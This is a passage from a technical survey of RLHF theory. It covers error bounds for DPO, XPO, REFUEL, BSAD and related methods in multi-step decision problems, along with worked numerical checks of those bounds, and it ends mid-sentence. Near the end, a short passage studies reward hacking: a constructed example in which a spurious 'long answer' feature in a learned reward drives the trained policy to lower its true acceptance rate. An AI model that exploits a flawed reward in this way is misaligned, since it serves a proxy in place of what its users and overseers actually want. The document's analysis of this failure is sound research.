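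$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_a|\hat Q_h(s_h,a)-Q_h(s_h,a)|\big)^2\Big]\lesssim\frac{H^2e^{2H}|A|^2\log(H\mathcal N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of candidate values. The proof takes $e^{-H}$ as the smallest possible probability, but with $|A|$ actions it can be about $e^{-H}/|A|$. Correcting this adds another factor of $|A|$ to the unsquared error.

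The second stage brings in errors from the next step. By the person's Bellman equation, the regression target differs from the true reward by

$$\underbrace{(\hat Q_h-Q_h)(s_h,a_h)}_{\text{error at step }h}-\gamma_{\text p}\underbrace{(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1})(s_{h+1})}_{\text{error at step }h+1}-\gamma_{\text p}\underbrace{\big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E[V_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h]\big)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

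The chance term averages out over many transitions, but the value error from step $h+1$ remains and ends up in the reward for step $h$. It doesn't affect the rewards for earlier steps, because the learner estimates each step's values separately.

In the running example, suppose the person counts the future in full and the learner's only mistake is to value the better action in A at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The learner then estimates the person's average value in A as 0.310 instead of 0.372. It therefore subtracts too little from the value of L and recovers a reward of 0.562 for L instead of 0.5. The estimated return of the best route through A is $0.562+0.4=0.962$, which is only 0.038 too low because the two reward errors have opposite signs. The bound adds absolute errors, so it does not account for this partial cancellation.

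For rewards and transitions that are linear in $d$ features, the final bound is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le c\,(1+\gamma_{\text p})\,|A|\,d^{3/2}H^2e^H\sqrt{\frac{\log(dHn/\delta)}{n}}.$$

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| $e^H\lvert A\rvert$ | converting choice probabilities into values |
| $1+\gamma_{\text p}$ | value errors from the current step and the next |
| $d$ and one $H$ | size of the uncertainty penalty |
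| $\sqrt d$ | the directions in feature space that the optimal policy uses |
| the other $H$ | adding the penalties over all steps |
| $c$ | coverage of the optimal policy by the person's behaviour |

The data need to cover only the optimal policy because the method is pessimistic. The dominant factor in the bound is $e^H$. The corresponding bound for observed rewards lacks the factor $e^H|A|$, and $e^H$ alone multiplies the required number of trajectories by $e^{2H}$, which is 55 for two steps and about 490 million for ten. Li and colleagues left open whether the $e^H$ factor can be improved.

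A short-sighted person should be easier to learn from, although the theorem does not use this. Their action values cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma_{\text p})$, which is 2 when $\gamma_{\text p}=0.5$. If the learner considered only values in that range, $e^2\approx7.4$ could replace $e^H$ at any horizon.

The assumption that one action has value zero in every state is strong. Rewards are never negative, so if the person gives future rewards any weight, this action must give zero reward and lead only to states where no further reward is possible. It must in effect end the episode, and many datasets contain no such action.

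### DPO from recorded comparisons

For one-step problems, Nika and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method on the same $n$ recorded comparisons. They assume that rewards are linear in $d_R$ features and that log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Leaving out logarithms and ridge terms, the gaps are

$$\text{two-stage: }\;D+O\Big(\Lambda_R\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\Big),\qquad\text{DPO: }\;D+O\Big(\Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\Big).$$

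$D$ is the discrepancy between the true gap and the regularised gap, and it is at most $\beta K(\pi^*)$. $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ measure coverage and are large when the compared pairs vary little along some direction in feature space.

The $1/\beta$ in DPO's rate comes from how DPO represents rewards. Its likelihood uses $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities as the reward, and comparisons determine this product with a squared error of order $d_P/n$. The log-probabilities therefore have a squared error of order $d_P/(\beta^2n)$. The regularised gap is at most about $\beta/2$ times this, which gives $d_P/(\beta n)$. With coverage included, the calculation gives a factor of $\Lambda_P^2$, whereas the theorem has $\Lambda_P$. The square is safer to use, because errors in poorly covered directions also contribute through their squares.

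If we treat $K(\pi^*)$ as a constant, the trade-off from the previous section gives a best temperature $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the whole bound is then of the same order. With 100 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, this suggests $\beta\approx0.1$ and an estimation term of about 0.1. At $\beta=0.01$, the estimation term would be about 1, the largest possible loss.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better on large samples if the two dimensions are equal, and that the two-stage method does better when there are fewer comparisons than features. But unlike the DPO bound, the two-stage bound holds for every $\beta$, even zero, and the penalty does not tighten it. If both methods use the same fixed $\beta$, the squared-error inequality from the previous section gives the two-stage method a regularised gap of order $d_R/(\beta n)$, apart from coverage and $\kappa$. The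 difference between the methods is then the number of features. DPO's theorem requires policy features that can express every candidate reward, so $d_P$ is at least $d_R$ unless some reward features are redundant.

The two-stage method and DPO compare differently when the reward is not linear in the features. If the best linear reward is off by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the two-stage bound grows by $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, however many comparisons are collected. DPO's bound grows by the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term of order $\beta$ times the divergence between the best policy in the class and the penalised optimum. Nika and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ shrinks this term if the divergence stays bounded. But the divergence may grow, because the log-probabilities of the penalised optimum scale with $1/\beta$. A fixed reward error of 0.1 becomes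 an error of 1 in the log-probabilities at $\beta=0.1$ and of 10 at $\beta=0.01$, so $\beta$ times the divergence need not shrink.

### DPO in deterministic MDPs

For discounted MDPs with deterministic transitions, Nika and colleagues apply the penalty to the divergence between the discounted visitation distributions $d^\pi$ and $d^{\text{ref}}$ of the learned and the reference policy. At the penalised optimum, $\beta\log(d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}})$ equals an advantage plus a constant. Along a trajectory, the discounted advantages add up to

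$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tr_t-V(s_0).$$

The two trajectories in a comparison start in the same state, so $V(s_0)$ and the constant cancel. The preference probability then depends only on visitation distributions, which DPO can fit directly. The regularised part of the bound still has the form $d_M/(\beta n)$, where $d_M$ is the number of features that describe visits.

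The horizon does not appear in this rate, but the constants can depend on it. Returns accumulate over the effective horizon, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards up to 1, two returns can differ by as much as 10, and the link constant can reach about 22,000. The paper's formula for the two-stage method mistakenly multiplies the exponent by $1-\gamma$ instead of dividing by it, which gives a constant of about 4 when the coefficients have length at most 1.

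Another difficulty is that the class of candidate distributions does not enforce consistency between states. In a real visitation distribution, the visits to a state must match the visits that lead into it. A fitted distribution may violate this, and then no policy produces it.

Nika and colleagues expect the two-stage method to have the advantage in MDPs with simple rewards. In a maze with one rewarded square, a single feature describes the reward, but the squares a good policy visits depend on the layout of the whole maze.

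### Why random transitions break the cancellation

With the usual penalty on action probabilities, adding up the soft Bellman equations along a trajectory gives

$$\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\log\frac{\pi^*_{\beta,h}(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref},h}(a_h\mid s_h)}=r(\tau)-V^*_{\beta,1}(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^*_{\beta,h+1}\mid s_h,a_h\big]-V^*_{\beta,h+1}(s_{h+1})\Big).$$

The last sum is zero when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, it subtracts the trajectory's luck, meaning how much better or worse the transitions turned out than expected. People's preferences depend on the return, including luck, but DPO fits them using only log-ratios, so it credits lucky transitions to the actions before them. Luck has mean zero, but its effect on the fit does not average out because the logistic function is nonlinear.

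Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble leads to a state with reward 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state with reward 0.5. (Rewards here exceed the usual limit of 1.) The gamble is better because its average return is 1.45. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model almost always prefer a winning gamble to the safe action, but they prefer a losing one only 38% of the time, so they choose the gamble in 44% of comparisons overall. With unlimited data, DPO therefore rates the gamble 0.24 below the safe action, although its true value is 0.45 higher. A two-stage learner that gives each final state its own reward would recover the rewards of 10 and 0.5, and would choose correctly given the transition probabilities.

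### Adding exploration to DPO

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, restrict their method, XPO, to deterministic transitions for this reason, though the starting state may be random and the learner need not know the transitions. They connect DPO to Bellman errors. Take any estimated Q-values $\hat Q$, with soft values $\hat V$, Bellman errors $b_h$ and the penalised policy $\hat\pi$ that follows from them. Then every trajectory satisfies

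$$\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=r(\tau)-\hat V_1(s_1)-\sum_{h=1}^Hb_h(s_h,a_h),$$

where $\hat\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the action probabilities along $\tau$. DPO makes the left side predict differences in return, which forces the summed Bellman errors of compared trajectories to agree. In this sense DPO learns a Q-function without fitting one explicitly.

Accurate predictions on recorded trajectories do not help if none of those trajectories contain good behaviour. Online DPO collects new comparisons from its current policy, but it has no mechanism for exploring actions that are unlikely under that policy. Xie and colleagues construct a one-step problem with two actions where the reference policy rarely takes the better one. If online DPO runs for at most $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, then with constant probability every policy it produces has a regularised gap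 of at least $1/8$. At $\beta=0.01$, this limit is about 134,000 rounds.

In each round, XPO draws a trajectory $\tau$ from the current policy and another, $\tilde\tau$, from the reference policy, and asks which is better. The next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau^{(i)})-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_+^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_+^{(i)})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_-^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_-^{(i)})}\Big),$$

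where $\tau_+$ is the preferred trajectory of each pair. The second sum is DPO's loss, and the first is the exploration bonus. By the identity above, a lower $\log\pi(\tilde\tau)$ on reference trajectories corresponds to a higher implied value $\hat V_1$ at the start. The bonus therefore favours the most optimistic policy that still explains the answers. If the optimism is justified, the policy does well. Otherwise, it visits new trajectories, whose comparisons correct the estimate.

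The proof splits the regularised gap exactly. For any policies $\pi$ and $\nu$, let $E_\pi(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}-r(\tau)$. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_\nu\big[\beta\log\pi(\tau)-\beta\log\pi^*_\beta(\tau)\big]+\mathbb E_\pi\big[E_\pi(\tau)\big]-\mathbb E_\nu\big[E_\pi(\tau)\big].$$

With the reference policy as $\nu$, the bonus controls the first average. The other two measure how well the policy predicts return differences between its own trajectories and reference trajectories, which are the pairs that XPO asks people about. After $T$ rounds, the best policy XPO has found satisfies, with high probability,

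$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\lesssim(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2T}{T}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on $|\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ for complete trajectories. The bound depends on the logarithm of $|\Pi|$, the number of candidate policies, which must include the penalised optimum. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution, which need not come from the reference policy, could cover the trajectories of all candidate policies. In the two-action problem, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference policy takes the better action.

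The bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can shrink with $T$ to control the true gap as well. The dominant factor is usually $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. If the total reward for an answer is at most 1, this factor is about 7.4, regardless of the answer's length. If each of the $H$ steps can have a reward of 1, the factor is $e^{2H}$, and the number of comparisons needed grows like $e^{4H}$. $C_{\text{cov}}$ can also be as large as $|A|^H$ when the policy class is very flexible.

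The theorem assumes that the learner minimises its objective exactly. The bonus makes this objective non-convex in general, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ falls.

### Regressing differences in future return

Conversations have random transitions, because nobody can predict exactly what a user will write next. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, treat the transcript so far as the state and the assistant's complete reply as the action, so $H$ is the number of turns. Their method, REFUEL, takes as given a reward model that scores whole conversations. Each iteration $t$ works as follows:

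1. Choose a turn $h$ at random and let the current policy $\pi_t$ talk with the user up to that turn, reaching state $s$.
2. Generate two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and let $\pi_t$ continue each conversation to the end.
3. Fit the next policy by least squares, so that the difference of its log-ratios predicts the difference between the two final scores:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\bigg[\Big(\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big)-\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)\Big)^2\bigg].$$

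The step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves in one iteration. The score difference is an unbiased estimate of $Q_h^{\pi_t}(s,y)-Q_h^{\pi_t}(s,y')$, and least squares fits the average of its targets, so luck averages out, unlike in DPO's logistic fit. In the gamble example, the average difference is $0.1\cdot9-0.9\cdot0.5=0.45$, which is correct.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest mean squared error of these predicted Q-differences over the iterations, measured each time on the current policy's own conversations. If the first policy is uniformly random and $\eta$ is chosen well, then after $T$ iterations at least one policy satisfies

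$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_t)\le2CH\sqrt{\frac{\log Y}{T}}+H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{state}}\,C_{\text{reply}}\,\varepsilon}{2}}$$

for any target policy $\pi$. $Y$ is the number of possible replies and $C$ limits the size of the fitted advantages. $C_{\text{state}}$ and $C_{\text{reply}}$ are the largest ratios between the target's and the current policies' probabilities of reaching a state and of choosing a reply there.

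The factor $H$ comes from the performance difference lemma, which adds up the advantages over the turns. The factor is $H$ rather than $H^2$ because REFUEL measures its errors in the states its own policies visit. The coverage factors translate those errors into errors in the target's states. The factor of one half appears because the difference between two independent replies has twice the variance of one.

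For language models, the first term can be very large. With 100,000 possible tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, $\log Y$ is about 11,500, so this term falls below $CH$ only after about 46,000 iterations. The proof uses $\log Y$ only to bound the divergence between the target and the first policy, so starting from a pretrained model that is already close to the target could make this divergence much smaller.

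The second term is small only if the regressions are accurate. For scores between 0 and 1, five turns, $C_{\text{state}}C_{\text{reply}}=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 0.71. The theorem does not give the number of conversations needed to reach a given $\varepsilon$. The coverage product can also make the bound looser than necessary. For the penalised learner in the running example, with the optimal policy as target, the product is about 12, but the largest ratio for any state-action pair is about 4, and the same proof works with that ratio.

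Gao and colleagues note that the method does not explore strategically, so it cannot be expected to match an optimal policy that its own policies do not cover. However, fitting reward differences allows a less expressive policy class than fitting the rewards themselves. If two replies both earn a reward of 1 and have features $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, no linear function of the features equals 1 for both, but a linear function can exactly fit the difference between their rewards, which is zero.

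### Multi-turn experiments

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-it on about 64,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user's turns. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

REBEL, an earlier method by the same group, uses the same regression for a single turn, so comparing its variants shows the effect of each change separately. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the five turns.

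| Conversation histories | Trained on last turn only | Trained on all turns |
|---|---|---|
| from the recorded data | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| from the current model | 54.2 | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Each change alone added about 2.7 points, and both together added about 5. Gao and colleagues write that training on the model's own conversations was consistently better than training on recorded ones, but this does not hold for every pair of results. With RLOO, a policy-gradient method, training on all turns of recorded conversations reached 50.2, while training on the last turn of the model's own conversations reached 48.0.

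REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversation, as expected if it removes a mismatch that builds up over turns. Its win rate rose from 55.2 at the first turn to 58.6 at the fifth, while Llama-3.1-70B-it's fell from 70.4 to 55.4. REFUEL led the larger model by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 at turn five, but its average win rate was lower, at 56.6 against 61.2. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the late lead is only weak evidence.

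In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the best alternative won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%.

### Duels from the last step backwards

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, learn the optimal policy without estimating rewards or values. Their algorithm, BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling), assumes finitely many states and actions and a single best action in each state at each step. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

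1. Explore so as to reach every state at the current step often enough.
2. In each state, pit two actions against each other. Run $M$ episodes with each action, following the policy already fixed for later steps, and ask a person which batch has the higher average return.
3. Once some action in every state has beaten each alternative in significantly more than half of its duels, fix these actions and move one step back.

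Unlike in the Bradley–Terry model, the person's answer is always correct for the two batches shown, so the only noise comes from the episodes.

A duel at step $h$ compares the $Q^*$ values of two actions only if the choices at later steps are already optimal. Suppose that in the running example the algorithm wrongly fixed the worse action in A. The route through L would then return $0.5+0.2=0.7$, the same as the best route through R, so L and R would tie. If the worse action's reward were 0.1 instead, L would return 0.6 and lose every duel even though it is the best first action, and more duels would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

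Zhang and colleagues handle this by making the confidence intervals wide enough that, with high probability, no step goes wrong. But small losses at later steps would be harmless. If the fixed policy loses at most $\xi$ from any later state, it reduces the difference between the best action and another by at most $\xi$, so the average returns still rank the actions correctly if the true difference is larger than $\xi$.

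Single comparisons can also mislead when transitions are random. The gamble from the DPO example is an instance of Zhang and colleagues' illustration. It beats the safe action in only 10% of single duels, those in which it pays 10. In larger batches, one payout of 10 is often enough to raise the gamble's average return above 1. A short calculation shows that the gamble wins 52% of duels with $M=7$ and 85% with $M=18$. The number of episodes needed to detect the better action is proportional to the batch size $M$ divided by the squared distance of that action's win rate from one half, so it is about 100 times smaller with $M=18$ than with $M=7$. It rises again for very large batches, because the win rate can hardly improve. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a similar problem, batches of 2 and 4 led to the wrong policy, and the number of episodes needed with larger batches first fell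 and then rose.

Let $\bar\Delta_h^M(s,a)$ be the optimal action's probability of beating $a$ in a duel, minus one half, and let $p_h^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches $s$ at step $h$. If $M$ is large enough that the optimal action wins more than half of its duels everywhere, BSAD returns an optimal policy with probability at least $1-O(\delta)$, using up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\frac{|S|\,|A|^3h^2M\log(1/\delta)}{\min_{s,a}\max_\pi\big[\bar\Delta_h^M(s,a)\,p_h^\pi(s)\big]^2}$$

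episodes, apart from further logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ is the number of states. The duels in each state contribute $|A|^2M/(\bar\Delta_h^M)^2$, and the exploration needed to reach the states contributes $|S||A|h^2/(p_h^\pi)^2$.

A batch size of order $D^2/\Delta^2$ is always enough, where $D$ is the range of the returns and $\Delta$ the smallest action gap in $Q^*$. The probability gap is then a constant, and the number of episodes becomes

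$$\frac{|S|\,|A|^3H^3D^2}{g^2}\,\log\frac1\delta.$$

$g$ is the smallest product of an action gap and the highest probability with which any policy reaches that gap's state at that step. With rewards up to 1 per step, $D=H$ and the horizon dependence is $H^5$. The general batch size can be much larger than necessary. For the gamble, $D^2/\Delta^2$ is about 490, but a batch size of 18 works well.

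The squared gap and the squared visitation probability are usually the dominant terms. Because the learned policy must be exactly optimal, a state that no policy reaches more than 1% of the time can multiply the number of episodes by 10,000, even though a mistake there lowers the expected return by at most $0.01H$.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than learning from rewards. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people compare batch averages without error. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model, they would choose the better of two batches only 52.5% of the time when the averages differed by 0.1. Establishing the better action would then take up to 400 times as many duels as with error-free answers.

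### Assumptions, horizon and coverage

The bounds in the table are not directly comparable because they limit different quantities. The XPO bound limits the regularised gap, the REFUEL bound limits the gap to a target policy that the learner's own policies cover, and the BSAD bound limits the number of episodes needed to reach a gap of zero.

| Method | Main assumptions | Horizon dependence | Coverage needed |
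|---|---|---|---|
| DCPPO (Li and colleagues) | known model of human choice, exit action, linear rewards and transitions | $H^2e^H$ in the gap | the person's behaviour covers the optimal policy |
| DPO in MDPs (Nika and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry answers, deterministic transitions, log-linear visitation | none explicit, but constants can grow like $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ | compared trajectories vary in every feature direction |
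| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry answers, deterministic transitions, exact optimisation | $e^{2H}$ in the gap if every step can pay 1 | some distribution covers the trajectories of all candidate policies |
| REFUEL (Gao and colleagues) | given reward model, accurate regressions, random transitions allowed | $H$ in the gap | the learner's policies cover the target's states and replies |
| BSAD (Zhang and colleagues) | error-free comparisons of batch averages, unique best actions, random transitions allowed | $H^5$ in the number of episodes if every step can pay 1 | some policy reaches each state at each step |

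## Checking what a bound says about a real problem

A correct bound can exceed the largest possible sub-optimality gap. This often happens when the bound contains exponential factors, so it is worth plugging in numbers from a real problem before relying on it.

### The check in five steps

1. Find the benchmark. The gap may be relative to the optimal policy, the penalised optimum, a well-covered target policy or a human. To convert it to the gap in true return from the optimal policy, add whatever separates the benchmarks, such as $\beta K(\pi^*)$ for a bound on the regularised gap.
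2. List the assumptions about people's answers, the reward, the transitions, the data and the optimisation. Note which of them the data can test.
3. Insert a number for every factor. If the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, set it to 1 and say so.
4. Compare the result with the trivial bound, which is the full range of returns. The gap of the policy already in use is a stricter comparison, if one can estimate it.
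5. Look for a lower bound for the same class of problems. A factor that appears only in the upper bound may come from the proof and not from the problem.

### A robot trained on 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a warehouse robot works in episodes of ten steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The reward is linear in 20 known features, and people have compared 100,000 pairs of complete episodes. For a pessimistic learner, the trajectory bound of Zhu and colleagues is

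$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is the difference between the average summed features of the optimal policy and those of a baseline.

The bound compares the learned policy with the true optimal policy. The theorem assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards are linear, transitions are known, and the search for the best pessimistic policy is exact. It includes no KL penalty. If the engineers add one with $\beta=0.1$, and the reference policy takes the optimal action a quarter of the time at each step, the penalty can add up to $0.1\cdot10\cdot\log4\approx1.4$ to the sub-optimality.

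Now for the numbers. We set $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Returns can differ by up to 10, so the link constant $\kappa$ is about 22,000. For the coverage factor $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ we take 5. The root-mean-square value of this factor over the compared pairs is always $\sqrt d\approx4.5$, so 5 means that the optimal policy differs from the baseline about as much as two episodes in a typical pair. The bound is then

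$$22{,}000\times0.0152\times5\approx1{,}670,$$

while no gap can exceed 10. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | $\kappa$ | Coverage factor | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 5 | 1,670 |
| Ten times as many comparisons | 22,000 | 5 | 530 |
| Half as many features | 22,000 | 5 | 1,260 |
| Returns known to differ by at most 5 | 150 | 5 | 11 |
| Comparisons of two-step fragments | 9.5 | 11 to 25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |

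The link constant makes the bound useless, and collecting more data is not a practical fix, since about 2.8 billion comparisons would only bring the bound down to 10. Shorter fragments help much more. If people compare fragments of two steps, the total rewards can differ by at most 2. The feature differences also shrink, which multiplies the coverage factor by $\sqrt5$ if the differences at successive steps are unrelated and by 5 if they all point the same way. In both cases the bound is informative, unless the robot's current policy is already closer to optimal than the bound guarantees. But people must then judge each fragment only by its rewards, ignoring how promising the robot's final position is.

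Guoxi Chen and colleagues' bound has no unspecified constant and covers a learner that maximises the plain estimate. If the features at each step have length at most 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 1, the gap in the original problem is at most 9,300. The bound is no more informative here, because it contains the same $\kappa$.

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\sqrt{d/n}$ for one-step problems, which is 0.07 here with the constant set to 1. They call their upper bound optimal up to constant factors, but they count $\kappa$ as a constant, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.07 and 1,670. The true difficulty is probably much closer to 0.07. If the returns in the compared pairs differ by 2 or less, the large-sample standard error of the estimated difference between the optimal policy and the baseline is at most $5/\sqrt{0.105\cdot100{,}000}\approx0.05$.

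### Rewards outside the model class

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that some combination of the 20 features equals the true reward. If none does, part of the error remains however much data people provide. In the earlier two-corridor example, if each step gives a reward of 0.51 on the left and 0.49 on the right, and the features are the same in both corridors, a learner with a uniform reference policy chooses at random. It loses 0.1 on average over ten steps, or 1 over 100.

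Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the effect of such errors on the regularised gap. Their learner works backwards through the steps. At each step it fits Q-values by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and computes the soft value of each state. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ be the largest error that remains, at any state and action, when the best function in the class approximates the target of this regression. Over $T$ episodes, the average regularised gap is at most of order

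$$\frac{H^2d}{\beta T}+\frac{H^3\varepsilon_{\text{app}}^2}{\beta},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the complexity of the function classes, summed over the steps. The first term shrinks as episodes accumulate, and the second does not.

The factor $H^3$ arises because approximation errors add up. The Q-values at an early step can be wrong by about $H\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, and an error of that size can add its square divided by $\beta$ to the bound at each of the $H$ steps. For $H=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, the remaining error is at most 1 if $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}=0.01$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}=0.05$, the formula gives 25, which exceeds the range of returns. For a learner whose Bellman errors never exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the earlier linear bound of $2H\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is tighter in both cases, at 0.2 and 1.0.

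The theorem requires the learner to know $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ or try several candidate values, and it assumes that the learner observes rewards instead of preferences. Hong and colleagues leave preferences to future work. They have no matching lower bound, so the dependence on $H^3$ may be improvable. They also note that a KL penalty may fail to protect against reward errors that are occasionally very large.

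A wrong reward does more damage once a policy starts to exploit it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature favored in the preference data. It gives an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate.

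In a similar constructed case, a short answer is acceptable 80% of the time and a long one 60%, and the learned reward is 0.7 times acceptability, plus 0.3 if the answer is long. The long answer scores 0.72 and the short one 0.56. A reference policy that chooses each half the time has an acceptance rate of 70%. After training with $\beta=0.1$, the policy chooses the long answer 83% of the time, and the acceptance rate falls to 63%. With $\beta=1$ it falls only to 69%, because the stronger penalty limits how far the wrong reward can move the policy from the reference.

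### A wrong preference curve

People may also rank behaviour by the right reward but answer with probabilities that do not follow the logistic curve. Suppose the probability of preferring one option is $0.5+\Delta/4$ for a reward difference $\Delta$ between −2 and 2. A learner that fits a logistic curve still ranks any two directly compared outcomes correctly, but its estimate of the difference between them is wrong. When the true difference is 1.8, people prefer the better option 95% of the time, and the learner estimates a difference of 2.9.

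With random transitions, this can reverse a decision. For example, a gamble might gain 1.8 relative to a safe action with probability 0.3 and lose 1 otherwise. The gamble is worse by 0.16 on average, but even with unlimited data the learner estimates that it is better by 0.11.

Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* avoids the problem by never converting answers into reward differences. In each round, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. It then generates $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ trajectories from the old policy in one batch and $D$ from the changed policy in the other, and asks for a vote on which batch in each pair is better on average. If the changed policy wins most of the votes, the parameters move in the random direction, and otherwise they move the opposite way. The preference curve can be unknown, as long as it is smooth, symmetric and increasing.

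After $T$ rounds, with well-chosen step sizes, the expected size of the gradient of the true return is at most of order

$$\sqrt{p}\,\bigg(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\bigg),$$

where $p$ is the number of policy parameters and $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the unknown curve at zero. $\varepsilon_D$ is a threshold above which comparisons of batches reliably favour the better policy, and it is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many votes.

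This result bounds a gradient rather than the sub-optimality gap, which can be large even when the gradient is small. In the two-step running example, suppose a policy always takes the better second action but goes left only 1% of the time. If a single logistic parameter controls the first choice, the gradient is $0.01\cdot0.99\cdot0.3\approx0.003$, while the gap is about 0.30.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using artificial preferences and 50 random seeds. All methods started from the same policy, trained to imitate an expert. The table shows the average return of the final policy. ZPG, their earlier method, resembles Sign-SZPO but uses an assumed logistic curve to estimate the size of return differences.

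| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic answers | HalfCheetah, linear answers | Hopper, logistic answers | Hopper, linear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and policy training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the answers followed the linear curve, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while the sign-based method lost about 50 on each. A wrong curve does not explain every weak result, because the two-stage method also did badly when its assumed curve was right. Its policy scored well on the learned reward but had a lower true return than the starting policy.

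*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* instead sets a budget for how far, in total, preference probabilities may depart from the assumed model. It proves upper and lower bounds on the total shortfall that depend on this budget in the same way. A fixed budget suits occasional lapses, but if a person's preference curve always differs from the assumed one, every episode uses up some of the budget, so it has to grow with the data.

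### Reward shift and clipped KL estimates

Even when the model class and preference curve are right, a reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and optimising the policy moves it away from those answers. Most implementations also estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers and clip extreme values. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting error for one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1.

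Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, before any clipping. The clipped penalty replaces a value outside the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ with the nearer end of that range. An engineer evaluates a fixed policy on $m$ prompts with $k$ answers each, using the learned reward and the clipped penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result differs from the policy's true penalised objective by at most

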